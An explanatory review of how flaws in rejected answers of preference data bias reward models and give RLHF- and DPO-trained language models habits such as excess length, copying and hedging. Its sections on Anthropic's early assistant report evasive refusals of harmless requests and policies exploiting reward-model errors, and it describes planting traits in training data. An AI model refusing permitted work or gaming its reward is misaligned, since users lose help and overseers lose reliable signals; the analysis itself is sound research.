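# How flaws in the rejected answers of preference data become habits of language models

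## How rejected answers shape a reward model and the policy trained on it

Developers build a chatbot in stages. A language model first learns to predict text in an enormous collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. The next stage, preference training, uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer labeled "chosen" and an answer labeled "rejected". In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many thousands of pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and treat it as a distribution, which assigns a probability to every answer it might give to a prompt.

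Rejected answers can share traits other than lower quality. They may be shorter if a smaller model wrote most of them, or lack bullet points if hurried annotators chose which answers to reject. A trait that differs between chosen and rejected answers for reasons unrelated to quality is an artifact. A reward model trained on such data can acquire a reward bias, giving answers with the trait lower scores regardless of their quality, and the policy then avoids the trait. The result is a quirk, a recurring habit that the developers never intended, such as answers that always run long. Researchers have reported such habits since 2019, but tracing a habit to its source in the data is harder, and showing that it began with the rejected answers is harder still.

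### From comparisons to scores

Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that a chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and that both may be wrong. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which answer they chose.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

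P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To train the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under those scores.

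Suppose a reward model adds a weight w to the score of every answer that has a certain trait, such as an opening caveat. If both answers in a pair have the trait, or neither does, w doesn't affect the difference between their scores, so only pairs that differ on the trait carry information about w. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its theory of why preference training makes models more agreeable on this observation.

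Let p be the share of those differing pairs in which the chosen answer has the trait. If nothing else predicts the label, the average loss on them is

−p ln σ(w) − (1 − p) ln σ(−w)

The slope of this expression with respect to w is σ(w) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(w) = p. Solving for w gives

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A trait gets a weight of zero if answers with it are preferred over answers without it half the time. If they are preferred only 40% of the time (p = 0.4), the weight is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.405.

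This derivation assumes that every comparison is equally lopsided. Shapira and colleagues show that when the margins vary, the quantity that matters is the average log-odds over the differing pairs. A few comparisons in which people almost unanimously reject the trait can then outweigh many in which they mildly favour it.

The two halves of the data enter symmetrically. Imagine two data sets in which the trait turns up independently in the two answers of each pair:

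| | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers with the trait | 50% | 40% |
| Rejected answers with the trait | 60% | 50% |
| Pairs where only the chosen answer has it | 20% | 20% |
| Pairs where only the rejected answer has it | 30% | 30% |
| p | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weight w | −0.405 | −0.405 |

If half of all ordinary answers have the trait, it is overrepresented among the rejected answers in data set A and underrepresented among the chosen answers in data set B. The reward model gives the trait the same weight either way, so nobody could tell from its scores which data set it was trained on.

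Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the same point in terms of guessing: the accuracy of picking the chosen answer from the trait alone is one half plus half the gap between the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have the trait, or 55% in both data sets. Collecting more pairs from the same sources does not shrink the gap. Averaging can also hide it. If a trait is more common among the rejected answers to mathematics questions but more common among the chosen answers to everything else, the overall gap can be zero while a model can still exploit both differences.

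Real data sets show gaps of this size and larger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train several popular reward models. When exactly one of the two answers was formatted as a list, the list was chosen and the plain prose answer rejected 65.5% of the time. When exactly one contained technical jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. If nothing else predicted the label, the weights would be 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

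### From scores to behaviour

A weight of −0.405 sounds harmless. How much it changes the policy depends on how hard the developers optimise against the reward model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. This KL penalty stops the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Its strength, beta (β), is a number that the developers set, and a small beta lets the policy move further. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

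new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Researchers call this an exponential tilt. When the reward is a sum of terms, one for each trait, exponentiating it gives a product of factors. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal policy is then the starting policy multiplied by a factor for each concept in the reward, provided that the concepts are statistically independent. An accidental trait therefore gets its own factor, just as helpfulness and accuracy do.

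Suppose that half of the starting policy's answers have the trait, that its weight is −0.405 because it lost six comparisons in ten, and that answers with and without it otherwise score alike. At β = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(−0.405), or about two thirds. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 3, and the trait's share falls from 50% to 40%. At β = 0.1 the exponent is ten times as large, so the odds are multiplied by (2/3)^10, or about 0.017, and the share falls to about 1.7%.

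The same arithmetic applies to traits that become more common. At β = 0.1, jargon, at 54.4%, would rise from half of all answers to about 85%, and list formatting to more than 99%. The starting share also matters. A trait with p = 0.6 that appears in only 1% of answers before training would appear in 37% afterwards, so a habit too rare to notice in the starting model can become conspicuous. A trait that the starting policy never produces stays at zero, because there is nothing to multiply.

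Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. In the extreme case, the score depends only on the penalised trait. If half of all answers have that trait, the kept answer has it only when all n samples do, which happens with probability 0.5^n, or about 6% for four samples and 0.0015% for sixteen. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this two-outcome case in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and prove that the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, about 1.8 for sixteen samples.

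Actual reward models behave less drastically, because the score also depends on other things besides the trait. Suppose the trait lowers an answer's score by 0.405 points, and the rest of the score follows a Gumbel distribution of scale one, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. With two samples, the trait's share then falls from 50% to 45%, and no number of samples brings it below 40%. If the rest of the score follows a normal distribution, which has a thinner upper tail, the share keeps falling as the number of samples grows, but slowly.

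The tilt formula can overstate how much RLHF changes a policy. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but practical runs stop short of it. Traits also occur together, so a policy can hardly avoid long answers without dropping some content that the reward model scores highly. Shapira and colleagues list other idealisations in their version of the theory, including unlimited comparison data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any preference. They also warn that under strong optimisation, a few answers with the trait and extremely high scores can dominate the outcome, and the trait can then become more common even though its average score is lower. The worked example is therefore a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect, not a forecast for any particular model.

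### Training without a separate reward model

Many open models skip the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the tilt formula around. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, the reward must also follow from the policy:

reward = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

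Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can compute the remaining implicit reward from the policy's probabilities, and they train the policy directly on the pairs with the same loss as before. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly in pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

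Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy at which this process would end. If the two answers in each pair are independent, it is

starting probability × (frequency among chosen answers / frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β)

up to a constant. Doubling how often an answer occurs among the rejected ones has the same effect as halving how often it occurs among the chosen ones. For the two data sets in the table, the formula reproduces the falls to 40% and 1.7%.

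Chosen and rejected answers may not influence the policy equally in practice, and researchers disagree about which matter more. Pan and colleagues held the chosen answers fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones, and saw little change in benchmark performance. They explain that two sets of rejected answers can lead to similar policies even if they differ greatly in regions where chosen answers are rare. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest that rejected answers matter more. They trained a model on pairs of mathematical solutions, all written by one model, using all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions. On science questions, training with incorrect rejected solutions gave scores of 57.1% and 57.3%, compared with 56.6% and 56.7% with correct ones. They connect this to earlier findings that DPO often works mainly by pushing the policy away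 from rejected answers, but a difference of about half a percentage point is weak evidence for that. Neither experiment measured habits, and a policy's tone or layout can change considerably without affecting its benchmark score.

### Where rejected answers come from

The oldest source of preference data is people who compare two answers and reject one. Lambert mentions a known weakness in their judgements called prefix bias, where the beginning of an answer has a disproportionate influence on the verdict. If an answer opens with a caveat, the annotator may therefore reject it before reaching its substance, so that opening caveats accumulate among the rejected answers.

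Developers also have the policy generate both answers and use the losing one as the rejected answer. This removes many artifacts, because the reward model doesn't learn to favour or penalise habits that both answers share. Flaws introduced during generation remain. If the software cuts answers off at a fixed length, the truncated ones will tend to lose because their endings are missing, and the reward model may learn to penalise length instead. Curci and colleagues discarded truncated answers from their data for this reason.

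A weaker model can supply the rejected answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) made this method popular by showing that training on pairs from two small models, with the larger one's answer always chosen, could match a far more expensive recipe on standard benchmarks. The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for an open model. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes pairs with chosen answers from a model of 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one of 0.6 billion. For other pairs, a judge compared answers from a pool of models. The developers always included weaker models in this pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. A wider gap in quality gives a clearer signal, but that signal also includes whatever else distinguishes a weak model from a strong one.

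Length is the obvious example. When Curci and colleagues generated every pair with the same two models, the chosen answer was longer in 81% of pairs, against 55% in a data set that drew on many models and a judge. Removing the length gap would not be enough, because formatting can also distinguish chosen from rejected answers. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, perfectly separated chosen from rejected solutions to mathematics problems. Policies trained on data from a single pair of models also did worse on benchmarks, which Curci and colleagues attribute to shortcuts of this kind. They did not remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

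Developers deliberately add faults to some rejected answers. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. To get a rejected answer, a developer gives the model the same request without the rule about the letter. More often, a model rewrites an existing answer to add a fault, but the rewriting also introduces other differences. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the jargon-filled version of a plain sentence about exercise is also considerably longer. A reward model trained on many such pairs, with the jargon version rejected, could learn to penalise length instead of jargon.

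The last source is the thumbs-down button. Each vote rates a single answer without comparing it to another, and some training methods can use these votes directly. Users may vote down an accurate answer because it contradicts them, so disagreement with the user could become an artifact of the rejected answers. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the effects of the prompt's topic and difficulty cancel in the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model trained on single votes lacks this protection and can learn to give low scores to answers about tax law because people dislike the subject.

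### What would count as evidence

Anecdotes are the weakest evidence that preference data caused a habit. Users notice that a model keeps doing something, and somebody suggests a plausible cause in its training. Such reports often come first and are sometimes right, but a habit can also come from pretraining data, SFT or the system prompt.

Correlation is stronger evidence. Researchers count how often a trait appears in chosen and rejected answers, as in the 65.5% figure for lists, or check whether it correlates with a reward model's scores. But traits tend to occur together. Answers with lists may also be longer and more complete, and a count doesn't show which of these traits the annotators liked.

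A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the trait being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite an answer to add the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions show the effects of rewriting. If the reward model consistently scores one version higher, it has a reward bias. The method doesn't show where the bias came from or whether a policy trained on those scores would learn the habit.

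Researchers can test the whole path from training data to model behavior with an injection experiment, in which they plant a known artifact in the data and measure its effect on the trained model. Bhalla and colleagues did this for traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness. They first rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an SFT data set, then made new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in a DPO data set, with the trait in the chosen answer and a neutral rejected answer. This was enough to produce each habit. The experiment shows that such data can cause a habit, but not that any company's data did. Because the preference pairs had the trait in the chosen answer, the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effects of rejected answers.

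The strongest test is to remove or relabel the suspect part of the real data and train the model again. If the habit disappears, that part of the data was needed to produce it. A habit that persists is harder to interpret. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often Olmo 3 gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Removing the 60,000 most suspect of roughly 260,000 pairs did not reduce the habit. Yet when they trained on only the pairs from the large and the small model, the rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with chosen and rejected swapped, compared with about 12% before preference training. The cause was in the data, but it was spread too thinly to eliminate by removing a subset.

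Even a swap as decisive as that one does not show that the rejected answers are at fault, because swapping labels, like deleting pairs, changes both the chosen and the rejected answers. In one data set in the table, the rejected answers have the trait too often, and in the other, the chosen answers have it too rarely, yet swapping labels or deleting pairs would affect the trained model identically in both. Training on the chosen answers alone provides a little more evidence. When Blank and colleagues did this, the habit rose by less than half as much as under DPO. This suggests that the contrast with the rejected answers mattered, but it does not show which side of the contrast was unusual.

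To test whether rejected answers cause a habit, researchers have to change them while keeping the prompts and chosen answers fixed. For data set A, they would replace rejected answers until 50% had the trait, keep their quality otherwise the same, and train again. The formula then gives a weight of zero, and a habit caused by this artifact should disappear. The same edit would not change data set B, because 50% of its rejected answers already have the trait. Geng and colleagues ran a small experiment like this on bold section headings, but most studies of model habits have changed both the chosen and rejected answers or neither.

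## 2019 to 2022: Copying, evasive refusals and hedging in the first trained assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the first detailed accounts of language models trained on human comparisons, and these accounts describe unintended habits. The researchers usually offered an explanation for the habits but rarely tested it.

Explanations for these habits include the instructions given to labellers and accidents of sampling. If developers tell labellers to reject answers that sound too confident, confident answers become common among the rejected ones. A reward model that then penalises confidence is reflecting those instructions, even if the developers regret the result. An artifact can arise without any such instruction, because of which models happened to supply the answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that there was no systematic plan for choosing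 the policies whose summaries labellers compared. A phrase that one weak policy used often could therefore have become common among the rejected summaries even though nobody objected to it.

### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers read a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best, so every label gave one chosen summary and three rejected ones. The largest runs used 60,000 labels, and the team kept collecting new labels as the model changed.

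The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though nothing in their design encouraged copying. When the team started with a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were 6% and 30%. The labellers preferred the copies to the human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of articles.

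Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations. Their instructions told labellers to penalise information that was not in the text and did not mention copying. The researchers also checked summaries for accuracy in sets of 30. The copying models got 26 and 29 right, while GPT-2 without extra training got six right in each set. Since paraphrases were so often wrong, labellers who rejected errors would mostly have rejected paraphrases, and the reward model could have learned to penalise rewording itself.

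That does not explain why labellers also preferred copies to summaries written by people. The researchers therefore suggest that some labellers took a shortcut. Seeing that a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking a paraphrase, so labellers who looked mainly for copying could work faster. Even accurate paraphrases would then lose to copies, and the preference for copying would be an artifact of how people worked. The researchers did not test either explanation, for example by telling new labellers to ignore copying and retraining the model. They also found that labelling was inconsistent. Two researchers shown the same four summaries picked the same one about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a hired labeller agreed less than half the time.

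A programming error in the same project showed more directly what a reward model learns from rejected answers. In a task where the policy had to continue a story in a happy mood, the error flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy still wrote fluent text but was trained to get the lowest scores. Labellers had been told never to choose sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

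In the earlier worked example, training cut a trait's share to 1.7%. Flipping the sign of the reward would raise it to 98.3% instead. This episode is unusual because the cause of the behaviour is certain. But labellers had rejected explicit text on purpose, so the episode is not evidence about artifacts.

### Hedging in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. An answer in the middle of a ranking is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so the negative data was not a separate collection of bad answers.

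The researchers noticed that the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. It then listed factors such as the ball's size, weight and density, the pumpkin's material and the distance between them, before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode. They picked this prompt by hand to illustrate the problem and did not report how often the model hedged.

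The developers suspected that the habit came partly from their own instructions, which asked labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and so trained the reward model to do the same. On this account, the developers chose to encourage caution, which suits uncertain questions, but did not choose for it to spread to easy ones, such as the question about pumpkins. The reward model apparently gave credit for caveats on those too.

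Ouyang and colleagues did not test this. They could have changed the instruction and collected new rankings, or counted how often hedged answers beat direct ones on questions with a clear answer. The hedging could also have come from SFT, in which the model learned to imitate example answers that labellers also wrote. But those answers averaged only 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts written by labellers and 88 for prompts from customers, so they are a less likely source of long hedges.

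The instructions printed in the paper are the ones for the final evaluations, so they do not settle the matter. Labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in those evaluations, but they had put helpfulness first when ranking the training data. The printed instructions also warn against one kind of hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise rather than reply that "It's not totally clear". Only later studies measured how reward models score hedged answers.

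### Evasion in Anthropic's assistant

At Anthropic, the unwanted habit was refusing to engage. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two kinds of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red teaming) and picked the more harmful answer. That answer was recorded as the rejected one, and the remaining answer became the chosen one by default. The initial data set had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

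Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Traces of this habit remained in the final model, which declined to say who the most beautiful person is because it was "just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters".

Bai and colleagues thought training had pushed too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's answers scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn such a score. On helpfulness prompts, the scores were still in the middle of the range. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy because β was only 0.001, and the researchers suspected they could have dropped the penalty entirely. In practice, how far the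 policy drifted therefore depended on how long they trained it.

They also blamed how they had collected the data. Each conversation continued from the answer that the worker picked, so red-teaming conversations kept getting worse. The data showed the model what not to do, but after the first turn it included no examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests.

The researchers partly tested the first idea. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts reduced the problem, and by adjusting the balance they could produce models that avoided every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. This supports the idea that the balance mattered. They had not yet tested whether having workers pick the more harmful answer was to blame, which would have required new data. In early versions of the task, workers had picked the less harmful answer, but some found this confusing while trying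 to provoke harm and made mistakes.

### How a refusal can teach more than harmlessness

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi. One answer is a five-word refusal, and the other is a hundred words of instructions. The refusal is harmless, but it is also short and does not engage with the question. If the reward model gives each of these three traits a weight, the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the sum of the weights, because the traits always occur together in pairs like this one.

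If the refusal wins 95% of such comparisons, the three weights must add up to ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Any division of that total among them fits the data equally well. In a simple model where all three start at zero, training raises them equally, to about 0.98 each.

The problem appears when both answers are harmless, as with the same short refusal and a longer reply that explains why breaking in is wrong and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. Both answers get equal credit for harmlessness, but the refusal also gets credit for brevity and for not engaging, about 1.96 in total. The reward model therefore predicts that people would prefer the refusal 88% of the time, although no labeller ever made that comparison. To separate the traits, developers need pairs in which both answers are harmless and only one engages, or in which the harmful answer is the short one.

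Helpfulness data should counteract evasion, since people who want a recipe reject refusals. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. In one handwritten test, their reward models strongly preferred a subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both kinds may first classify the prompt and then score the answer accordingly. If so, it would reward evasion only on prompts that resemble red teaming, which might include a user's complaint about a bad day.

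Evasion also appeared without reinforcement learning. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) drew sixteen answers at a time from an ordinary language model and kept those that the reward model scored highest. They remark that the resulting answers tended to be harmless by being evasive. The reward model therefore already gave higher scores to evasive answers than to the language model's other answers.

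The real pairs were messier than the wifi example. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen answers in Anthropic's harmlessness data:

| Chosen answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or printing symbols | 44.5% |
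| Harmful: won because the other answer was worse | 43.7% |

Few of the chosen answers were proper refusals, and far more were failed answers. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that a model could learn to fail on purpose. But they sorted only the chosen answers, so we can't tell from these shares alone how strongly the data favoured evasion.

The audit did find that, by an accident of sampling, the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the red-teaming prompts, while "American" and "old" were more frequent in the helpfulness prompts. A reward model that sorts prompts into these two kinds could treat a mention of a religion as a sign of danger. When the auditors trained small models on the data, the models showed more excessive caution about some demographic groups than about others.

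### The Constitutional AI response

Anthropic returned to the problem in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which states that the earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. Workers had compared answers only on harm, with no instruction to prefer a reply that engaged. This choice about what counts as a good answer probably produced a lot of data favouring evasion. A footnote adds that asking workers to pick the more harmful answer may have contributed. Picking the more harmful answer in a pair gives the same label as picking the less harmful one, but it changes which answer the conversation continues from, and this affected which answers the researchers sampled.

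The new method replaced human judgements of harm with a written list of principles. A model trained only to be helpful answered red-teaming prompts, criticised its own answers according to a principle and rewrote them. The researchers trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers. This model then produced pairs of answers, and another model judged which was less harmful. These judgements gave 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. They report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive".

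This does not show which part of the old process had caused the evasion. Both the judge and the answers it compared were new. The answers came from a model trained on rewritten answers, which were rarely evasive, so few pairs could teach evasion and the starting policy had little of the habit to amplify. The new answers alone might have been enough to prevent evasion, even with the old labellers. The people who evaluated the finished models also had new instructions to prefer an explanation over an evasive reply if both were equally harmless.

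The researchers also trained an assistant on the old human labels for comparison. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and they suspected that it was becoming more evasive while evaluators marked down evasive replies. This is consistent with evasiveness growing with optimisation, but the researchers did not count evasive replies.

When trained too much, the new assistant scolded users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to red-teaming prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The answers seemed to improve, but the researchers did not measure this either.

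### What researchers knew by the end of 2022

By then it was well known that a policy can exploit its reward model. Bai, Jones and colleagues had measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that reward model's errors.

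This method can expose quirks that come from one half of the data. But if an artifact appears throughout the data set, both reward models learn it and their scores still agree, so the method could miss a habit like evasion. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may share weaknesses.

Outsiders had little to examine. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Anthropic published its comparisons, but in 2024 Chehbouni and colleagues still knew of no earlier outside audit of any preference data set. None of the researchers who reported copying, hedging or evasion had traced the habit to a measured difference between chosen and rejected answers. Length was easier to start with, because counting words doesn't require judging what they mean.

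## 2023 to 2026: Long answers and terse ones

RLHF tends to make answers longer. Researchers had noticed this by 2020 but mostly attributed it to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length, and traced the tendency back through the reward model to the preference pairs.

The researchers used three data sets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The pairs in Stack come from technical question sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD consists of conversations in which a model wrote both answers and was given an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected one. For each set, the researchers trained a reward model and a policy from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then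 the usual algorithm for RLHF.

"A Long Way to Go" (2023) sorted answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after RLHF within each band, so any remaining gain could not come from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
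| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The SFT model's answer to why adults don't roll out of bed was one sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, the answer was seven sentences long and included a remark about medication for restless sleepers. On Stack, less of the gain came from length, perhaps because the SFT answers were already close to the 256-token limit.

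For the last row of the table, the researchers scored each answer as 1 − |length/target − 1| instead of using a reward model. This score is highest at a target length and does not depend on the content. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, favored the resulting policies about as much as those trained on human or synthetic preferences.

The annotators responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone did nearly as well as the ordinary RLHF policy with answers about half as long, averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced more text, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. A policy that must write more while staying close to ordinary text may add description instead of repetition. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to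 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

### From the pairs to the reward model

The chosen answer was usually longer in all three sets, but the size of the imbalance is a poor guide to what the reward model learned. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance and the strongest correlation between score and length. A correlation shows how much of the variation in scores goes with length, so it can be high simply because the reward model has learned little else. The WebGPT reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score only 61.5% of the time. In most training pairs, it scored the two answers almost equally. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, even if it was the rejected answer.

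Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data. If more pairs had a chosen answer that was 20 tokens longer than had one 20 tokens shorter, they deleted the surplus, and did the same for every other length difference. The three sets responded differently:

- On WebGPT the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but so did most of the reward model's skill. Its accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
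- On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Other traits that accompany length may have kept it alive, though the researchers did not identify any.
- On Stack the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens. That is shorter than the 203 tokens of the SFT model it started from.

The Stack result is good evidence that preference data can control length in both directions. The simulated annotators preferred the short answers to those of the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time, so terseness was not a defect here. But the researchers deleted whole pairs, so the result cannot show whether the rejected answers were responsible.

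DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. In contrast, the scores of a reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, as one would expect when short refusals are the preferred answers.

### Adding longer rejected answers

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, came closer to editing the rejected side. They started with 700,000 pairs from eight public sources. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of them, and in several of the sources very short answers were overrepresented among the rejected ones. Their method adds pairs instead of deleting them:

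1. Take a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and borrow the four answers that belong to two other, randomly picked prompts.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own answers with each borrowed answer and label the borrowed one rejected, because it is off topic. This gives eight new pairs.
3. Pair the borrowed answers with each other and label every such pair a tie, which gives six more.
4. Run a reward model trained on the original data over a random half of the new pairs. Keep a pair only if the predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label.
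5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones that survived.

The final data set had 2.4 million pairs, and its chosen answers were on average shorter than its rejected ones. The filter must have caused this difference, because before filtering every answer appears four times as chosen and four times as rejected, which makes the average lengths equal. The original reward model presumably favoured longer answers, so it made many of its worst mistakes, which step 4 keeps, on pairs with a long off-topic answer and a short relevant one.

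The researchers used both reward models to pick answers from Google's Gemma 2 model and to label pairs for training it with DPO. For comparison, they included ODIN, an earlier method that scores length and quality separately. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

| Method and reward model | Characters per answer | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
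|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, original | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Best-of-8, new | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Best-of-64, original | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Best-of-64, new | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| DPO, original | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| DPO, new | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| DPO, ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |

Answers became between 29% and 42% shorter, but the new reward model seems to have lost most of its bias towards long answers without gaining one towards short answers. It picked answers of the same average length from 64 samples as from eight. A reward model that penalised length would have picked shorter answers from 64, because it would have had more short ones to choose from. The result therefore doesn't quite show that longer rejected answers produce a terser policy.

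A reward model can also predict the labels of the added pairs more easily from relevance than from length, because the rejected answer is about something else. Once the model has learned to give the relevant answer a lead of, say, five points, the Bradley-Terry formula already predicts the label with 99.3% confidence, so little error remains to push the weight on length down. Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version, adding 25% more pairs in which a prompt's originally rejected answer was labeled as better than another prompt's chosen answer. Compared with ordinary RLHF, answers shrank from 230 to 139 tokens on WebGPT, stayed about the same on Stack and grew from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

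Much else in the data changed too. Half of the new winning answers in step 2 had been rejected in the original pairs, the ties were new, and the data set more than tripled in size. The new reward model was less accurate on reasoning questions (90.6% against 94.6%), although its overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues did not run the cleaner test of making the rejected answers longer but equally good and on topic, and changing nothing else.

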